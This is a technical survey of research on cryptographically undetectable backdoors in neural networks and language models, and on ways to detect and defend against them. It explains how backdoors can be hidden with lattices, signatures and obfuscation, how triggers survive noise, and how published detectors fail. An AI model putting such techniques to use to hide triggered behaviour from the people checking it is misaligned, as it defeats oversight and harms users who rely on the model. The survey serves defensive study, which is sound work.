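The researchers put the backdoor strength at roughly 10⁹, but their own figures give 2 to 4 × 10⁸. Even the lower figure is huge, but it comes from a comparison with only three particular algorithms, whereas the definition of strength covers every efficient adversary.

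The planted values lie far outside the range where the theorem guarantees statistical undetectability. They correspond to a κ of about 10⁻¹⁰, while 2^(−n/m) is about 0.001, 0.03 and 0.1 for the three matrices. With 10 rows, the chance that an honest matrix has any solution as good as the planted one is about 10⁻⁷¹. An examiner with unlimited computation who found the planted vector would know that somebody had tampered with the matrix. A rough calculation suggests that if the researchers had planted vectors at the edge of the proven range, the same searches would have given ratios of only about 20, 1 and 0.4.

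Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that such small values of κ make the honest and tampered models statistically distinguishable. They consider it plausible that no efficient test can tell them apart, but leave this open. If no such test exists, the backdoor would be much stronger than the theorem promises, though unlimited computation could detect it.

A very small κ also makes the key easier to find with LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors. In trials on matrices with up to 50 columns and 3/10 as many rows, LLL failed to find the planted vector when κ was at least 10^(−m/3). The researchers expect rounding errors to stop LLL on larger matrices for any κ, but an attacker could use higher-precision arithmetic. The researchers do not report trying stronger lattice algorithms.

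They also applied a standard test of normality, which checks whether a set of numbers follows a bell curve. Every row of a tampered matrix passed, with a p-value above 0.1. This is weak evidence, because planting z mainly affects one particular combination of the weights and hardly changes the distribution of individual weights. In these experiments the planted vector was all ones, so anyone could have exposed it by adding up the 100 weights in each row of A and seeing that every total was almost zero. A real supplier would prevent this by choosing the signs of the vector's entries at random.

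### Proving where a model came from

The secret vector z can also serve as proof of a model's origin. A company that planted z during training can later reveal it. Anyone can then run the model on z and on the all-zero vector, and check whether the outputs are closer together than an outsider could make them. If the lattice assumption holds, nobody else can produce such a vector, even with the full model.

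Revealing z works as proof only once, because anyone who sees z can repeat it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that could convince others that the company knows a suitable z without revealing anything else about z. They expect this to be practical because the check is so simple, but they have not built it.

This mark is part of the first layer, which the model needs, so a thief with a copy of the model cannot simply cut it out the way she could remove the signature check that Ngo and colleagues attach to a classifier. The large backdoor strength also lets the mark tolerate small changes, because Az can grow by many orders of magnitude and still be smaller than anything an outsider could achieve.

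Knowing z shows that someone generated the first layer, or got z from whoever did. This is weaker than the claim by Bogdanov and colleagues that the public can use the check to identify who trained the model. Another firm could copy that layer and train new layers on top of it, and the original company's proof would still work. The guarantee also covers only the model as the company released it. A thief could change the first layer of her copy by about 1% so that a vector of her own collides, and then present a valid proof for that copy. To settle such a dispute, the company would need separate evidence, such as a dated record of its original weights.

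## How far the proofs reach towards modern networks

The signature backdoor works on any model, regardless of its depth or how the supplier trained it. Goldwasser and colleagues state the theorem for classifiers, but the proof of undetectability also covers language models, which continue a piece of text, called a prompt, one word or word fragment at a time. A tester who can only send prompts, such as a customer who uses the model over the internet without receiving its weights, would again have to forge a signature to detect the backdoor.

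A supplier who hands over the weights must also hide the backdoor's check. This has been proved possible for far fewer models than when the weights stay private, and each proof makes a specific assumption about what an honest supplier would have delivered.

### Hiding the check with obfuscation

Kalavasis and colleagues hide the check by obfuscating the entire network. They use indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equal-sized programs computing the same function was the original. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build iO from natural cryptographic assumptions.

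The honest supplier converts his trained network into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The dishonest supplier does the same, but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it.

iO alone does not hide this addition, because a circuit with a working backdoor computes a different function from the original. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this with a pseudorandom generator that stretches a seed of λ bits into 2λ bits. The supplier picks a secret seed and stores the generator's output on it, r, in the circuit. The circuit reads the low-order digits of each input as a candidate seed and a signature. If the candidate seed also produces r and the signature is valid for the rest of the input, the circuit gives the answer that the supplier wants. Otherwise it answers as the original would.

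The proof goes from the backdoored circuit to the original in two steps:

1. Replace r with a random string of 2λ bits. Anyone can build the obfuscated network from r, so a tester who noticed the change could also tell the generator's output from random bits. A good generator rules this out.
2. Remove the backdoor. The generator has at most 2^λ outputs among 2^(2λ) strings, so a random r is one of them with probability at most 2^(−λ). If it is not, no seed opens the backdoor and the circuit computes the same function as the original. By the definition of iO, no efficient tester can then tell the two apart after obfuscation.

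A tester's advantage is at most the sum of what she could gain at each step, and that sum is negligible. The signature is not needed for this argument, but it makes the backdoor non-replicable because a customer who reads the seed from one altered input still cannot sign another.

When the circuit is converted back to a ReLU network, some inputs can be misread, because the network's output changes continuously while bits jump between 0 and 1. To correct for this, the network runs the circuit on 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of an input with n coordinates and outputs the median answer. Only a minority of the copies can fall close enough to a rounding boundary to be misread. The published proof also assumes that the backdoored circuit gives similar answers on neighbouring inputs, which is false where the backdoor switches on. The backdoor still works, because the key holder's altered inputs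 lie exactly on the rounding grid, where the network can misread at most one copy.

### Language models with two personalities

Text lacks the low-order digits that can carry a key in images and loan applications. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues therefore assume a steganographic function that hides a string of bits in a prompt and an inverse that recovers them. Their backdoored language model contains an honest model and a malicious one. It behaves like the malicious model when the hidden bits satisfy a secret condition, and like the honest model otherwise. If iO, one-way functions and a steganographic function exist, any language model can carry such a backdoor, and no efficient tester can distinguish the backdoored model from the obfuscated honest model.

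The definition requires only that the hidden bits be readable, not that the altered prompt keep its meaning or look natural, so the attack is only as inconspicuous as the assumed function. Kalavasis and colleagues give the example of a code where a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common typo for 1. A random 128-bit seed hidden this way would put typos in about 64 of 128 words, which most readers would notice.

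This version also leaves out the signature, because text does not divide neatly into a part to sign and a part that can hold the signature. Anyone who decodes one triggered prompt therefore learns the seed and can reuse it in other prompts. Kalavasis and colleagues leave non-replicable backdoors in language models to future work.

### The trouble with an obfuscated baseline

The main objection to these theorems remains that the honest supplier has to deliver an obfuscated network too. Kalavasis and colleagues compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code while keeping the source code private. But iO's guarantee covers only programs of the same size, so the honest supplier would also have to pad his circuit with idle gates to match the size of the backdoored one. For a language model, the padding might have to be as large as a second model.

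Obfuscation also removes most of the advantage a buyer gets from having the weights. In the ideal case, someone who holds an obfuscated program can learn nothing from it beyond its outputs. The theorem therefore extends black-box undetectability to buyers who have the weights, but only if they accept weights that nobody can interpret.

Choudhary and colleagues describe indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as still impractical, so no honest supplier delivers networks obfuscated this way, and buyers currently have no reason to accept them. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. They leave open whether a weaker cryptographic tool would be enough, or whether the less computationally demanding obfuscation methods that programmers already use could give a practical version.

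### Tampering before or after training

Without obfuscation, a proof has to account for the distribution of the trained weights. The reduction for random features works because the honest first-layer weights are Gaussian by design. Training changes random starting weights through thousands of small adjustments that depend on the data and the architecture, and nobody has a formula for the resulting distribution.

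A supplier could avoid this problem by tampering only with the starting weights and then training honestly, but training may destroy the backdoor. The theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues avoids this risk because it concerns networks whose first layer is left untrained.

The supplier could instead tamper with the weights after training, when she can check that the backdoor works. But honestly trained weights follow no known distribution that she could imitate. Two papers from May 2026 tamper with image classifiers after training, and they deal with this problem differently.

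### A theorem about noisy copies

Choudhary and colleagues use noisy copies of a clean network as their baseline. They hide sparse secret directions in the noise and prove that detecting them is as hard as sparse PCA. The changes affect only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, where every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The earlier layers, which turn the image into a list of features, are unchanged.

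They tested the backdoor on a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The datasets were CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (43 classes of traffic signs). The trigger, the alteration that activates the backdoor, changed each pixel value by at most 24 of 255 brightness levels. The table gives averages over ten runs, in per cent.

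| Dataset | Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, backdoored | Triggered images given the chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 |
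| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 |

Success on traffic signs varied widely, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 points.

Choudhary and colleagues ran three published detectors, which try to reconstruct a trigger and test whether it is suspiciously effective. Each examined 90 backdoored networks and 90 noisy copies. Added together, the reported rates imply that Neural Cleanse flagged 30 backdoored networks and 31 copies, FeatureRE 29 and 28, and UNICORN 28 and 15. The first two did no better than guessing, but UNICORN's gap is larger than chance would usually produce. The paper summarises the results as a mean advantage of 0.12, but this figure averages absolute differences between groups of ten networks, which tend to be above zero even for a detector that flags networks at random.

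Measuring accuracy would have worked better than any of the three. ResNet-18 loses about nine points of accuracy on SVHN when backdoored, while the noisy copies lose at most 0.2 points on any dataset. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could recognise many of the backdoored networks from their accuracy alone, though not the transformers on CIFAR-10, which lose only 0.2 points. White-box undetectability is supposed to rule out such differences. The experiments do not show networks with this property, but they do not refute the theorem either, because it describes what happens as the layers grow and gives no bound for layers of the size tested.

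The noisy copies are also not quite equivalent to the original. They gave the same label on 97.2% to 99.97% of images, depending on the network and dataset, so the argument that every sound detector must accept them holds only approximately.

After 20 passes of further training on a few hundred clean images, the backdoor still worked on over 99% of triggered images in two of the three CIFAR-10 networks. In ResNet-18 on SVHN, however, its success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1%.

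### A conjecture about natural weights

In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that no ordinary training process produces the noisy copies. They keep naturally trained weights as the baseline, so they have no theorem. Kristian Gjøsteen, who reported the bias in Dual EC in 2006, is a co-author.

Their backdoor strengthens a direction that the network already uses to separate two classes. They tested it on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images (blood cells, skin lesions and tissue). For each network they chose eight pairs of classes and tried to make images of the first class look like the second. In the backdoored networks, the trigger worked on 85% to 100% of images.

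The same triggers also worked on the clean networks, causing misclassification of an average of 53% of images across the 16 cases, compared with 93% in the backdoored networks. In one vision transformer, the backdoor raised the rate of misclassifying one type of white blood cell as another from 0% to 89%. In another, the rate of misclassifying cars as trucks rose only from 91% to 95%, a difference within the margin of error. Some of the measured success therefore comes from ordinary adversarial examples.

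Accuracy fell by at most three points in the transformers, but by up to nine in ResNet-18. Neural Cleanse did not detect the backdoor in any of the 16 cases. The researchers also tried to disable it by removing weights, limiting their size or adding noise, and stopped when accuracy fell by 5%. At that point, the backdoor still worked on 35% to 100% of triggered images.

Eggen and colleagues say they have no proof of full white-box undetectability. The main obstacle is that the distribution of trained weights is unknown. A reduction would have to turn samples of a hard problem into networks with that distribution, and nobody knows how. Another obstacle is that the secret direction separates two known classes instead of being random, so a tester can estimate it. The hardness of sparse PCA depends on the tester not knowing the direction. The researchers also have no rule for how strong the change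 can be before it becomes detectable.

They conjecture that no practical test can find the change, because trained weights already vary strongly in some directions, so an unusually large variance might come from something the network learned. This suggests that a spectral test would raise many false alarms, but this reasoning does not cover other tests. The conjecture also assumes that the buyer cannot train clean networks for comparison, which is plausible for a hospital that outsources its training but not for a large AI company.

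### The results side by side

| Result | Models | Honest baseline | Undetectability | Assumption | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | The original model | Black-box | One-way functions | Proof |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine units | One hidden layer, random features | Gaussian first layer | White-box | CLWE | Proof; small implementation by Collins and colleagues |
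| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU units | One hidden layer, random features | Gaussian first layer | White-box, advantage tends to zero | Sparse PCA | Proof |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any network; language models if text can hide a key | The same model, obfuscated | White-box | iO and one-way functions | Proof |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers with fully connected final layers | Noisy copies of a clean network | White-box, advantage tends to zero | Sparse PCA, and conditions on the clean network | Proof and experiment |
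| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet-18 and vision transformers | Ordinary trained networks | White-box, conjectured | No practical test exists | Experiment |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with an untrained first layer and later layers that roughly preserve distances | Gaussian first layer | Statistical, up to a small advantage | None for hiding; lattice problems for protecting the key | Proof and small experiment |

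No proof in the table shows white-box undetectability against ordinary, fully trained networks. Only the signature and obfuscation results apply to language models.

### Detecting backdoors in language models

Researchers who study backdoor detection in language models usually plant the backdoors by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on poisoned examples in which a word, phrase or topic serves as the trigger. Several detectors from 2026 find such backdoors well, although most of the tests are small.

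*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. It flagged every backdoor in tests on GPT-2, Qwen and SmolLM2. The detector sets its threshold at the highest score among a few clean models. The first version wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained in smaller steps than the rest. A corrected version flagged none of the six and still caught all the backdoored models in that trial. But with only six clean models, a detector that wrongly flags a third of all clean models would still flag none about 9% of the time. On Qwen, the threshold came from a single clean model, and the weakest backdoor scored only 34% above it.

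*BackFlush* (2026) uses the observation that a model with one backdoor learns another more easily. In tests on Llama-3.2-1B, models that already had backdoors started with a noticeably lower loss when new triggers were added. The gap was about the same whether the model had one backdoor or nine.

Other detectors look for the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares the internal activity of a suspect model with that of a model trained to match it, and ranks groups of prompts by how much the two models' activity still differs. In all eight backdoored models tested, four of the researchers' own and four from third parties, prompts related to the trigger stood out clearly from harmless ones. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner tries to make a model reproduce the poisoned examples it memorised, then searches them for recurring strings.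 According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It works mainly on fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context.

Testers who can only send prompts do much worse. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested six fine-tuned models by feeding each model's output back to it as the next prompt. This exposed a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. On clean models, the feedback method raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds, while repetition raised none in 1,200. Neither method found anything on one of the six models.

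Other detectors monitor a model in use and flag triggered prompts. Researchers often measure them by AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports values above 0.94 for several methods on a simple trigger, once the model had learned it well. On a trigger that depended on a user's biography, two methods based on internal activity were close to guessing. The paper's own method was nearly perfect on that trigger and reached 0.987 to 0.992 on the simple one in Llama 3.1 8B. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one and eight billion weights in which a fixed sequence switched the output from English to French or German. Features of the models' internal activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the researchers found these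 features using the known triggers, which a buyer would not have.

### Why the detectors and the theorems can both be right

The experiments show that certain detectors catch many backdoors, but these are of a different kind from the ones that the theorems state no efficient detector can find. Even a detector that caught every backdoor ever planted by fine-tuning would not contradict any of the theorems. To contradict one, it would have to distinguish that theorem's backdoored models from its honest baseline, with an advantage that persists as the models grow. None of these language model detectors was tested on such models.

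The theorems also don't show whether backdoors planted by ordinary training can be detected. Each proof relies on the supplier designing the difference between the honest and backdoored models so that detecting it would require solving a problem believed to be hard. When someone fine-tunes a model on poisoned examples, the training process determines what changes inside the model, and nothing guarantees that the change is hard to find.

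Experiments suggest that it is often easy partly because trained triggers tend to be imprecise. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also produced the harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. In one of the activation-matching tests, the trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter. The detector also reacted strongly to prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter and to prompts about obsession with other fictional franchises. A tester can come close to such a trigger by chance and notice that something is wrong. If the backdoor checks a signature instead, a signature with one wrong bit fails as completely as a random string, so the tester has nothing to notice without a valid signature.

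A supplier could give a language model this kind of trigger. In 2024 work described by Eggen and colleagues, Andis Draguns and others built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. No efficient tester can trigger that backdoor, even with access to all the weights. But the construction is not fully white-box undetectable, so a tester may still be able to detect the backdoor.

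## Defences that do not require finding the backdoor

A buyer can take precautions against a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. She can control how the supplier trains the model, average its answers over noisy copies of each input, reconstruct each answer from the model's answers to other inputs, or screen inputs as they arrive. Theorems support all four methods, but only under conditions that many real models do not meet. Fine-tuning and pruning are easier to apply, but the evidence for them is mostly experimental.

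### Controlling how the supplier trains the model

A firm plants the random-features backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, so it can still truthfully prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to rule out this tampering. The buyer can supply the random numbers, the firm can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them together, as long as at least one server is honest.

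The simplest option is for the buyer to send the firm a short random seed, which an agreed pseudorandom generator stretches into all the random values that training needs. Both sides should fix the data and the code before the buyer reveals the seed, because a firm that knew the seed in advance could adapt them to it. If the firm generates the random values itself, it can derive them from a public seed that nobody controls, as careful designers do for cryptographic constants.

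Servers that do not trust each other can use a coin-flipping protocol. Each server picks a random string and publishes a commitment, which fixes the string without revealing it. Once all the commitments are public, the servers reveal their strings and combine them by exclusive or. The result is random if at least one server picked its string at random, because the others had to commit to theirs without seeing it.

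A dishonest server that opens its commitment last can still refuse to open it if it dislikes the result. If the others restart each time, ten refusals let it choose among eleven results. This would help it get a weakness that appears in one draw out of ten, but it would not help it plant the random-features backdoor, because an honest draw almost never contains a usable key.

If the random numbers are sound, a valid proof shows that the model came from the honest training algorithm, so the firm planted nothing during training. The model may still have ordinary adversarial examples.

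Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model because it runs for a long time, often uses randomness and involves far more computation. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), researchers considered such proofs impractical for large neural networks until very recently, and most early systems covered only simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees.

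The survey describes a newer system, Kaizen, which combines the proofs of many successive training steps more efficiently. It calls this kind of improvement essential for moving beyond toy examples. *ZKBoost* (2026) covers XGBoost, a popular method that adds up the predictions of many decision trees. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a proof of training for large language models.

Even a proof that took little computation would not protect a buyer who relies on the supplier to choose the training method. The supplier could recommend a network design that includes a signature check, or a special distribution for the starting weights, and then prove that it followed its own method exactly. The buyer would still have to judge whether that method hides a backdoor, which is the problem that reviewers of Dual EC faced. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case considerably harder than outsourcing computation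 alone, and leave it to future work.

If the supplier collected the training data, a proof of training also certifies a model that learned from poisoned examples. ZkAudit, a system described in the survey, offers some help. The supplier commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can later request other computations on the data and weights, but they will only find problems they think to test for. These proofs can keep the data private but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, so suppliers may refuse to take part.

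### Averaging over noisy inputs

A buyer can also change how she uses the model instead of how it is trained. In randomised smoothing, she makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of each copy, runs the model on the noisy copies and averages the scores.

Suppose a bank's model takes one input x and gives a score between −1 and 1, where a negative score means "reject". It gives −0.8 to every x near 5, except between 5.02 and 5.04, where a backdoor makes the score 1. A key holder whose application has x = 5 changes it to 5.03 and gets it approved. If the bank instead averages the model's scores over many copies of the input, each with random noise added (σ = 1), fewer than 1% of the copies fall between 5.02 and 5.04. The average score is then about −0.79 at both 5 and 5.03, so the bank rejects both applications.

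Other small changes fail too, however the supplier designed the model. Noisy copies of 5 and 5.03 have almost the same distribution, with a total variation distance of about 0.012. For any score between −1 and 1, the two averages can therefore differ by at most twice that, or 0.024.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for inputs with d coordinates, the smoothed scores of two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most 3.85·r/σ. The bound requires no assumption about the model or the data. The buyer can only estimate the smoothed score, but if she averages the scores of about 1,100 noisy copies, her estimate will be within 0.1 of it with 99% confidence, regardless of d.

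Smoothing can also make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. The theorem bounds this loss of accuracy by assuming that ordinary inputs are spread uniformly over some region and that the correct score changes by at most L per unit of distance. Under these assumptions, smoothing adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error. If the assumptions fail, the buyer can still measure the loss of accuracy on data that she withheld from the supplier.

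The guarantee is weak at ordinary input sizes. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example with L = d^(−3/4), which is 0.001 for d = 10,000 coordinates. Noise with σ = 0.5 adds at most 0.1 to the average error. But the theorem guarantees a change in score below 0.25 only for alterations of length up to about 0.03. Calculating the overlap of the distributions directly raises this limit to about 0.16, which is still much less than the alteration of length 1 made by changing one bit from 0 to 1.

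A supplier can also defeat smoothing with a larger trigger. If the key holder moves an input by 5σ, the noisy copies of the changed input hardly overlap with those of the original, so the model's average outputs for the two can be completely different. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a supplier who knows how much noise the buyer will add can prepare for it.

An error-correcting code lets a trigger survive noise that damages part of it. Suppose the trigger is a secret 128-bit password, the supplier repeats each bit 101 times, and the model recovers each bit by majority vote. If noise flips 30% of the positions, only about one vote in 75,000 gives the wrong bit, so the whole password survives in more than 99.8% of noisy copies. Noise this strong would ruin most classifiers without disabling the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues note that such codes can also strengthen the signature backdoor.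 The supplier would then have to protect the signed message as well, because noise in the message makes the signature invalid.

The random-features backdoor survives smoothing for another reason. Adding its key s to practically any input, including a noisy one, reverses the score, so the score at x + s + t is roughly the negative of the score at x + t for every noise vector t. Averaging over t preserves this relation. Enough noise would bring both averages close to zero, but it would also make the classifier useless.

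Some backdoors need no trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2024) gives the example of a tax office that buys a model to detect fraudulent returns. The supplier could keep a secret list of people whose returns the model always accepts. Smoothing does not help, because the supplier can corrupt the model's answers on everything close to a listed person's return without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy.

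### Reconstructing the answer from random points

The defence in the 2024 paper avoids corrupted neighbourhoods by querying the model at random points, most of them far from the input in question. This is possible for functions with random self-reducibility, meaning that one can compute their value at any input from their values at random inputs. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) traces the idea to Goldwasser and Silvio Micali's 1984 work on encryption. Manuel Blum and others later used it to turn programs that are correct on most inputs into programs that are almost certainly correct on every input.

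Suppose a program should multiply numbers by 3 modulo 101, but a saboteur has made it wrong on 10 of the 101 possible inputs, including 20. The correct answer for 20 is 60. Instead of running the program on 20, the user picks a random number, say 57, and runs the program on 57 and 64, which add up to 121, or 20 modulo 101. The program returns 70 and 91, which add up to 161, or 60 modulo 101.

Each of the two numbers, taken by itself, is equally likely to be any of the 101 inputs, so the chance that at least one of them is corrupted is at most 20/101, or about 20%. If the user repeats the procedure 25 times and takes the most common answer, the chance that she gets the wrong result is at most about 1 in 3,000, even though she never learns which inputs are corrupted. The saboteur may know the method and may have chosen the input 20, but cannot predict u.

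This method relies on arithmetic that wraps around, but most models take inputs from a limited range of real numbers, such as 0 to 10. To reconstruct the answer for 1, the user would need the model's answers for a random u and for 1 − u, which is negative for nine out of ten choices of u. The model's accuracy on ordinary inputs is no evidence that its answers outside the range are correct.

To solve this problem, Goldwasser and colleagues have the buyer draw a uniformly random point x from the permitted region and take the line from the input x* through x to the region's edge. She picks a second point x′ on that line, with probabilities chosen so that x′ is also uniformly distributed over the region. A linear function changes at a constant rate along the line, so she can extrapolate its value at x* from the model's scores at x and x′. She repeats this with new points and takes the median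 of the results.

This method loses precision. In high dimensions, random points tend to lie far from x* and close to the region's edge, so x and x′ are close to each other. Suppose they are at distances 0.99 and 0.98 from x*, with scores of 0.600 and 0.596. The slope is then 0.4, and the estimated score at x* is 0.204. If the scores were 0.601 and 0.595 instead, the slope would be 0.6 and the estimate 0.007. Errors of 0.001 in the model's scores therefore change the estimate by almost 0.2.

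The theorem requires the model to be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs to guarantee an error of at most δ on every input, where n is the number of coordinates. For n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the model's error on most inputs must be at most 0.00005. The buyer needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with n, whereas training a new linear model would take on the order of n examples.

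The supplier can still choose where the result falls within this margin of error. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second method that prevents systematic bias if the errors in the true labels are random and not malicious. The buyer estimates the bias by comparing the model's answers with some labelled examples, then subtracts it. With this method, the error also grows as about n^0.9 instead of about n, which is 63 instead of 100 for n = 100.

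For a polynomial of degree d, the buyer queries d + 1 points on a line through x* and fits a polynomial to the answers. This can multiply the error by about (nd²)^d, ignoring constants, which is 160,000 for n = 100 and d = 2. Some growth is unavoidable if she wants the true value at every input. In a high-dimensional ball, a polynomial can equal 1 at the centre but be almost zero nearly everywhere else. Random points practically never fall near the centre, so she cannot use a model that is accurate at random points to tell whether the true value at the centre is 1 or 0.

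### Rebuilding a model from its largest weights

The same paper also shows how to produce a complete clean model for certain functions of bits. If one writes the bits as 1 and −1, every such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some of the bits. For example, the rule "approve if at least two of the three conditions a, b and c hold" is

½a + ½b + ½c − ½abc.

The method covers functions whose nonzero weights all have size at least τ, which is ½ here. If the supplier's model is wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, or about 0.17%, then each of its weights is within τ/3, or about 0.17, of the true weight. The four parities in the rule therefore have weights of size at least 0.33 in the supplier's model, and all other parities have weights of size at most 0.17.

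The Goldreich–Levin algorithm queries the supplier's model to find all the parities with large weights. It almost certainly returns the same four parities no matter which backdoor the supplier planted. The buyer then estimates their weights from her own labelled examples and discards the supplier's model. The supplier has almost no influence on the result, because the result's distribution is within negligible total variation distance of one that does not depend on the supplier's model.

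This can take much less computation than learning from labelled examples alone. It works, for example, for functions that depend on only about log₂ n of their n input bits. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these functions from random examples, but a buyer with a fairly accurate model, backdoored or not, can rebuild them in polynomial time.

All these repair methods need only query access. They assume that ordinary inputs are spread uniformly over a known region and that the true labels nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or a function with large parity weights. Photographs and loan applications are not uniformly distributed, and nobody has shown that their labels follow such simple rules. A buyer who knows that her task is linear can usually train her own model, so the linear method mainly saves labelled data.

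Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence and show that repair cannot be efficient for every function. If the correct labels have no structure, the model's answers at other inputs give no information about the correct answer at x*, so querying the model is no better than collecting new labelled examples. They leave open whether repair is possible for broader classes of real-world data. *Learning Randomized Reductions* may help answer this, since it describes a method that automatically searches for self-reductions and then formally verifies them.

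### Screening inputs as they arrive

A defender may not need to repair the model if she can recognise a triggering input when somebody submits it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game over an agreed class of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from the class.
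2. Chance draws an input x* from the distribution. This is the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to f on x* but differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a new random input, or f* with x*, and has to say which. She can read the function's full description.

The defender wins if she answers correctly. The class is defendable if she has a strategy that almost always wins, even against an attacker who knows the strategy. In the bank's case, a random applicant might bribe the firm to change the classifier before delivery so that it approves that one application.

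The trigger x* must be drawn at random after the attacker has fixed f. Suppose, for example, that every function in the class approves exactly one input. If the attacker knew x* first, he could choose an f that approves only x* and an f* that approves only some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that approves one random input, and an unrelated random input, so she could only guess whether she had f or f*. If x* is drawn after f is fixed, f almost certainly rejects it, so f* must approve only x*. The defender can then recognise x* because it is the only input the function approves.

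Christiano and colleagues show that without limits on computing time, defence depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible combination of answers. For VC dimension d, the defender's best probability of winning is about 1 − dε, apart from a constant factor, and never below one half. She can therefore win reliably only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

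In the winning strategy, the defender runs the suspect function on a random sample of inputs and learns a new function from the answers. The backdoor changes so few answers that the sample probably contains none of them, so on the input that has just arrived, the new function usually gives the answer the suspect function would give without the backdoor. She repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote and raises the alarm if the result differs from the suspect function's answer. With d = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶, samples of about 200,000 inputs limit her chance of losing to about 0.15%. With ε = 1/1,000, the samples can contain only about 200 inputs, and the bound gives no guarantee.

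No strategy can do much better. If there are d equally likely inputs and every combination of answers is possible, the attacker can reverse the answer on one input and get a function that looks as ordinary as the original.

The best general learning method takes exponential time, but if an efficient algorithm can learn the class, the defender can use it and her defence is efficient too. She does not always need to learn, however. A decision tree tests the input's bits one at a time until it reaches an answer. Christiano and colleagues prove that for uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how many tests the tree made.

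Suppose each tree has 1,000 possible endpoints and the backdoor affects at most 2⁻⁴⁰ of all inputs. A random input passes through 20 or more questions with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. Suppose the trigger passes through a questions in the honest tree and b in the backdoored tree. Every input that gives the same answers as the trigger to all these questions receives the same two conflicting outputs, so the trees differ on at least 2^−(a+b) of inputs, and a + b must be at least 40. A random trigger almost certainly passes through fewer than 20 questions in the honest tree, so it must pass through more than 20 in the backdoored tree. A defender who flags every input that passes through 20 or more questions catches the trigger after running the tree once.

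For circuits of polynomial size, efficient defence is impossible in general if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist. The attacker takes as f an obfuscated pseudorandom function that outputs one bit. Once he knows x*, he punctures the function's secret key. A punctured key still computes the function everywhere except at x*, where the correct bit looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key. The proof then turns f into f* in two steps:

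1. Replace the key with the punctured key and store the correct answer for x* separately. The circuit still computes the same function, so obfuscation hides the change.
2. Replace the stored answer with the opposite one. Anyone who could efficiently notice this could also predict the pseudorandom function at x* from the punctured key.

The resulting f* differs from f on only one of 2ⁿ inputs. Yet no efficient defender who has both the circuit and the trigger can do noticeably better than guessing.

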